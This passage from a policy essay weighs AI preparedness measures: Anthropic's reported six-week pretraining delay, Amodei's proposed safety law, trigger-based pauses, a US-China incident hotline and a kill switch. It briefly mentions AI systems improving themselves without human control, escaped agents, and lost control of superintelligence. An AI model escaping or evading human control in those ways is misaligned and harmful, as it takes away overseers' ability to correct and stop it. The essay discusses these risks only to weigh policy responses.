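People who favour preparedness should welcome companies that explain AI to lawmakers before a crisis, but the danger is that only the companies will be ready. If a cyberattack cuts off the water supply and Congress wants a law within two weeks, it will probably start from whatever draft is available. Congress could run its own exercises now and publish draft emergency powers, so that people outside AI companies have time to object.

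The rehearsals also depend on a forecast. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. This forecast is specific enough to worry the public but too vague to score, because it doesn't include a probability or a definition of "major". Companies that take it seriously enough to plan for such an event could publish both.

### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast. Two months later, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,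 2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend.

Anthropic delayed because it had raised its own standard and then decided that it had not met it, although no published trigger required the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought it did not go far enough. A delay can use up much of one company's lead and still barely slow the industry if other companies keep going.

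The delay counts against the view that companies only talk about preparedness. So does Amodei's support for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements:

- assessments of risk
- testing and auditing
- "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's
- a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself with no effective human control
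- slower development of the most advanced models.

Until such a law passes, though, Anthropic can end its delay at any time. The complaint about binding limits is therefore a good argument for legally requiring companies' preparations, but a weaker one against preparing.

### Three groups of measures

Focusing on preparedness can settle debate about some measures more fully than others. Some measures would be useful in nearly every future, some should wait for a trigger, and some make sense only if a particular forecast is right.

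| Group | Examples | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in nearly every future | Incident reporting, government experts who can test AI, practice at running hospitals and power companies by hand | Who pays and who is responsible |
| Dependent on a trigger | Pausing a training run after a model passes a hacking test, licensing AI agents in banks, extra help for workers if AI displaces many of them | What sets it off, who measures it and who can change it |
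| Justified only if a particular forecast is right | Banning superintelligence, delaying it until 2040 by treaty, racing to build it first | How likely a disaster is, how long it would take to make AI safe, and what rival countries would do |

Governments can see the value of preparedness measures without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. The two governments are competing over AI, but both have reason to want a warning about escaped agents. Amodei also says a White House accord has recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators.

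A measure can fail even if people agree on it. A hotline helps only if someone is willing to admit a problem and call. Reports also need checking. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's collection of AI incident reports, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), presents the disputed break-up of the Preparedness team as a fact. Still, these are problems of design and staffing that people with very different views of AI can solve together.

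Focusing on preparedness only partly resolves disagreement about triggers. People may agree that a company should pause when a model becomes dangerous, yet disagree about the evidence required. A rule that applied when a company could not rule out a critical capability would have covered Astra from 7 August, whereas one that required the company to conclude that the model had the capability would not have applied until about 1 September. The first rule would catch more of the dangerous models but also stop more harmless ones.

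Sarma and colleagues argue that security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous model would be far worse than building a testing programme too early. This is a strong argument for having the tests ready, but a weaker one for setting a very low threshold for pausing, since each unnecessary pause costs money and delays useful products.

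Some triggers also need technology that may not work. Curi reports that a proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support from both parties and some companies, but that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems. A company could test a switch on its own servers but could not use one on models that people have already downloaded.

The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland shows where preparedness stops being much help. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do so much good. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international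 agreement.

Both men want to prepare, but they disagree about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe. If it takes a year or two, Amodei's approach could work. If it takes ten years, a few six-week delays will make little difference. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Officials would need that argument and a forecast of what China would do to choose between the two policies.

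The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and it wants something like *Plan A* soon because it doesn't know how much time is left. Its case for a treaty depends more on another prediction, that companies racing each other would either lose control of superintelligence or give a tiny group of people enormous power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that prediction, so they could support the hotline and the evaluators while opposing the treaty.

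Supporters of a national race to superintelligence also rely on a forecast that the winner could control what it built and would stay far enough ahead for the victory to matter. A government that chooses neither the treaty nor the race is assuming that it can still change its mind later.
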